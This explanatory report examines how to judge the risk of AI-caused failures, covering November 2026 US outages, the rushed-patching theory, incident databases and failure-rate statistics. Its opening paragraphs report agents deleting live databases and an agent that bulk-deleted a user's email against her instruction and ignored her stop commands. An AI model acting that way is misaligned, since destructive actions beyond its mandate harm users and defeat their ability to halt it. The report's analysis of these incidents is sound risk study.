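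Huang argues that the harm in such incidents comes from the combined outcome of many operations, which nobody approved, so the usual question of who gave the agent too much authority misses the problem. A user approves a task in ordinary language, while the permission settings cover single operations, such as running a command. A log could list 47 approvals, each of them reasonable, without showing what they would lead to together.

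Huang gives the example of a Meta researcher who told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her agreement. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began to delete messages in bulk. Several stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to end the process by hand. Huang favours asking users to approve the intended end state before work starts, and cites a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate only tasks whose outcome a machine can verify.

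The argument fits the email case well, since each deletion looked harmless but the total did not. It is less helpful for Kiro and PocketOS, because deleting a live environment or database is a single, recognisable operation. A lock requiring a second person's approval would have caught it without any check on the final outcome.

### The outages of November 2026

Kiro and the agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage directly. A series of outages in the United States between 12 and 17 November 2026 raised the possibility that AI can contribute to a failure without touching the system that fails. The air traffic failure of 13 November was one of them. Microsoft and the other organisations gave these causes, most of which ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collected:

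| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect from July, which extra traffic and missing capacity triggered |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A slowdown during scheduled maintenance |

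#### Microsoft

Microsoft gave by far the fullest explanation. In July it had begun to install a fix on its gateway servers, which handle traffic for Microsoft 365 services such as Outlook. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under certain loads. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks and saw no problem for more than three months, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Its load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe. The failure then grew as follows:

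1. An unrelated issue took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. If traffic stayed the same, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more.
2. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and video service, to the gateway that also served its email system.
3. At the busiest time of the US day, the load triggered the defect. As servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to others, which then failed too. More than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*.
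4. Engineers restarted servers, but requests that had piled up in the meantime overwhelmed them again. The faulty code was also months old, so the usual procedure for undoing a recent update did not work.

Load shifted between servers much as it shifted between power lines in the 2003 blackout. Staged release would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, but it can miss defects that don't appear early. This one needed a combination of load and hardware that did not occur until November. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reported that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but its account explains the whole sequence without AI.

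#### The banks and the other companies

JPMorgan Chase disclosed much less. The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* places the bug in "on-premise hardware systems" and reports that the bank described the trouble at other banks as slow transactions with JPMorgan. An FBI official traced the fault to a software release that the bank had made earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Both explanations could be true, since a new release can contain a bug, but they don't establish whether the release was a security fix.

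The stated causes at United, Apple and Marriott are too vague to assess. The union for United's pilots added only that the problem had affected several apps for pilots, including crew messaging.

#### The NSA

The NSA called its outage a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television the same day that agencies and companies had been patching PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly afterwards. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that AI had helped to find the flaws being patched.

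The flaws could let attackers take over a server without a password. OpenAI and the security firm Calif reported them independently on the same day in August, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). PHP's developers kept the flaws secret while preparing a fix, but details leaked on 20 October, one day before the planned release. US agencies told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect their systems, and several European governments took websites offline.

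This is the best-supported link between AI and any of the outages, because a senior official made it publicly. It is weaker evidence of haste, because the NSA's network failed nearly four weeks after the fix came out, which should have left some time for testing. However, Clayton put the PHP update only about ten days before the failure.

### Whether a rush to patch caused the outages

Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were behind the week's outages, according to a *Washington Sun* report that relied on three unnamed people. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated the report but cautioned that Stanciuc's outlet had not verified it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the NSA failure and the "banking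 outages".

A surge in software patches is a plausible cause of the recent outages. AI tools find flaws much faster than people did, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations hurry to install the fixes. One security executive told Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. These patches also change components that many other programs depend on.

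The number of fixes has grown. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Stanciuc cited. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that one AI model had exposed, Forlini reported.

If a company installs 50 patches a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, it can expect one outage every 20 months. With eight times as many patches, it can expect one every two and a half months, even though each patch is no riskier than before. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each patch, it can expect nearly one outage a month. In the formula for the yearly rate of large harms, AI would then have raised the number of faults, while conventional software and hardware determined how far each one spread.

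The risk has probably increased less than the figures for flaws suggest, because one update can contain hundreds of fixes and a company may install them all at once. The risk depends on how many separate changes the company makes and how much of the system each one alters, and the published figures don't cover either.

The theory also fits some outages much better than others. It fits the NSA's, and it may fit JPMorgan's if the faulty release was a security fix. It fits Microsoft's poorly, because Microsoft had installed the defective code gradually, months earlier. The air traffic failure began with the replacement of old cables. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) noted that only the NSA outage had an explicit and public link to AI.

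#### Separate causes and shared pressure

Clayton told the House that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called each one "distinct", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The head of the agency that supervises national banks described JPMorgan's outage as an isolated incident.

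These statements don't contradict the patching theory. A surge of patches could explain why the outages happened in the same week even though none caused another, just as one thunderstorm can bring down several power lines.

Several experts thought there was too little evidence to draw any conclusion. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reported that Marcus Rogers of Purdue University objected to companies that claimed not to know the cause but were already sure it was not a cyberattack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind all the failures, but would not rule it out.

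T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "statistically improbable" that the outages were pure coincidence, and suggested a shared cause, such as a supplier, an update or AI. Whether he is right depends on how often such outages normally occur. Assuming they occur independently, if the country averages one notable outage a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 1 in 1,700, or about once in 32 years. If the average is two a week, the chance is about 1 in 60, or roughly once a year.

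The average depends on what counts as notable, and that standard probably changed during the week. According to ABC News, only a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems. Marriott's customers had trouble signing in to a website. Neither problem would have attracted much attention in a quieter week. The count also varies with the source. Forlini listed outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan, but JPMorgan said that it was the only bank with a fault and that the others noticed the problem only when dealing with JPMorgan.

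#### The cost of not patching

The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* accepts that patches for flaws found by AI caused the trouble at the banks and the NSA. It argues that AI may still have prevented something worse, because attackers could have found the same flaws first. This is reasonable for the PHP flaws, given what they allowed attackers to do. But nobody can count attacks that did not happen, and patching is urgent partly because attackers use AI too.

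Delaying a patch is also risky, though the risk differs greatly between flaws. Of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, according to a researcher whom Vicens and Anand interviewed. Organisations usually don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, so they can't tell which patches they can safely take longer to test. Google has also warned that attackers now use AI to study new patches and build attacks on the flaws those patches repair.

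Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection has become dramatically better but correction has not sped up equally. If so, the danger should be temporary, falling once organisations can test patches faster or have worked through the backlog. One security specialist told Forlini that he expected the danger to peak and then decline.

### Why lists of incidents don't give a likelihood

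Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm that involves AI. They help explain how things go wrong but can't show how likely failures are, mainly because they don't record how often people used AI without trouble. The deletions at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS would imply a much higher failure rate if they came from 1,000 uses of coding agents than if they came from a billion.

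Selective reporting can also make AI seem responsible for a larger share of failures than it is. Suppose AI agents wrongly delete 20 live databases in a year, and half of the cases reach the news because AI is interesting. People and ordinary scripts wrongly delete 1,000, but only 1 in 500 of those cases is reported. A reader would find ten stories about deletions by AI and two about the rest, although AI caused only about 2% of the deletions.

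AI's role in incidents can also be underreported. The public learned of Kiro's role because employees talked to a journalist. If a program fails because of code that an AI model wrote months earlier, the incident report may never mention the model. Huang cites a finding that nearly 80% of organisations with autonomous AI can't trace what it is doing in real time, so many of them might not know when it contributed to a failure. The developers of the agents could supply some of the missing figures, but few do. Huang also cites a survey of 30 leading agents, which found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluations.

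Counting all outages avoids having to decide whether AI was involved. The Week's *Blackouts*, from December 2025, reports experts as saying that outages were not becoming more frequent, but that a few large companies now carried so much of the internet that a minor fault at one affected many more people. At Cloudflare, a web security firm, for example, a file unexpectedly doubled in size and brought down services including ChatGPT. If they are right, the rate of faults is steady but the probability that a fault escalates is rising, for reasons unrelated to AI. But the article gives no figures for the trend, and it appeared before the 2026 surge in patches.

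### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of AI with people or conventional programs would give them all the same tasks and access, and count failures against the same measure of exposure.

Tasks matter because organisations don't hand them out at random. In an invented company, agents make 9,000 routine changes and 1,000 risky ones in a year, while engineers make 2,000 routine changes and 8,000 risky ones:

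| | Failures in routine changes | Failures in risky changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9 of 9,000 (0.1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 29 of 10,000 |
| Engineers | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) | 81 of 10,000 |

The agents are twice as likely as the engineers to fail at either kind of work, but their overall failure rate is barely a third of the engineers' because they get the easier jobs.

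An agent's level of access can also make its record misleading. An agent that works only on copies of a database cannot delete the original, so its clean record reflects its restricted access as much as the model's reliability. If a company then gives it access to the live system, that record is weak evidence of how safely it will work there.

Exposure is the number of chances to fail, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose a team adopts an AI tool and doubles its monthly changes, while the share that cause an outage stays at 1 in 500. The tool looks harmless if the team counts outages per change, but the number of outages per month has doubled. The rate per change is the better measure of the tool's quality, although customers experience the monthly rate.

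Existing tests meet only some of these conditions. Rabanser and colleagues' airline test counts its tasks properly, but it compares AI models only with each other. The database test that Fu and colleagues cite includes people, but it measures successful repairs, not how often a failed repair does lasting damage.

### How much a clean record proves

Companies often defend a tool by pointing out that it has never caused a serious failure. The *rule of three* gives a rough idea of what such a record is worth. If something has gone right n times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

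3/n

at 95% confidence. The rule follows from asking how high the failure rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An agent with 300 clean tasks behind it could therefore still fail once in 100 tasks, and it would need about 300,000 clean tasks to support a claim of no more than one failure in 100,000.

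The approximation is poor for very small samples. Lemkin's eight good days with the Replit agent give 3/8, or about 38%, while the exact formula gives 31%. Either way, those eight days were compatible with a serious failure roughly every three days.

The rule also assumes that each trial is independent and that conditions stay the same. Microsoft's faulty fix ran for over three months without trouble. If each of about 100 days counts as a trial, the daily risk could still have been as high as 3%, or about one outage a month. Counting every server on every day would give a far lower limit, but those trials would not be independent, because the servers shared the same defect and could all come under heavy load on the same day. Conditions also changed when the extra Teams traffic arrived, and the fix had hardly been tested under them.

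Comparing two low failure rates takes even more data. Suppose engineers make 1 damaging error in 10,000 tasks and an agent makes 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 235,000 tasks for each. A large software company might make that many routine changes and could randomly assign them to agents or engineers with the same permissions. A small company like PocketOS would have too few tasks of its own to detect the difference.
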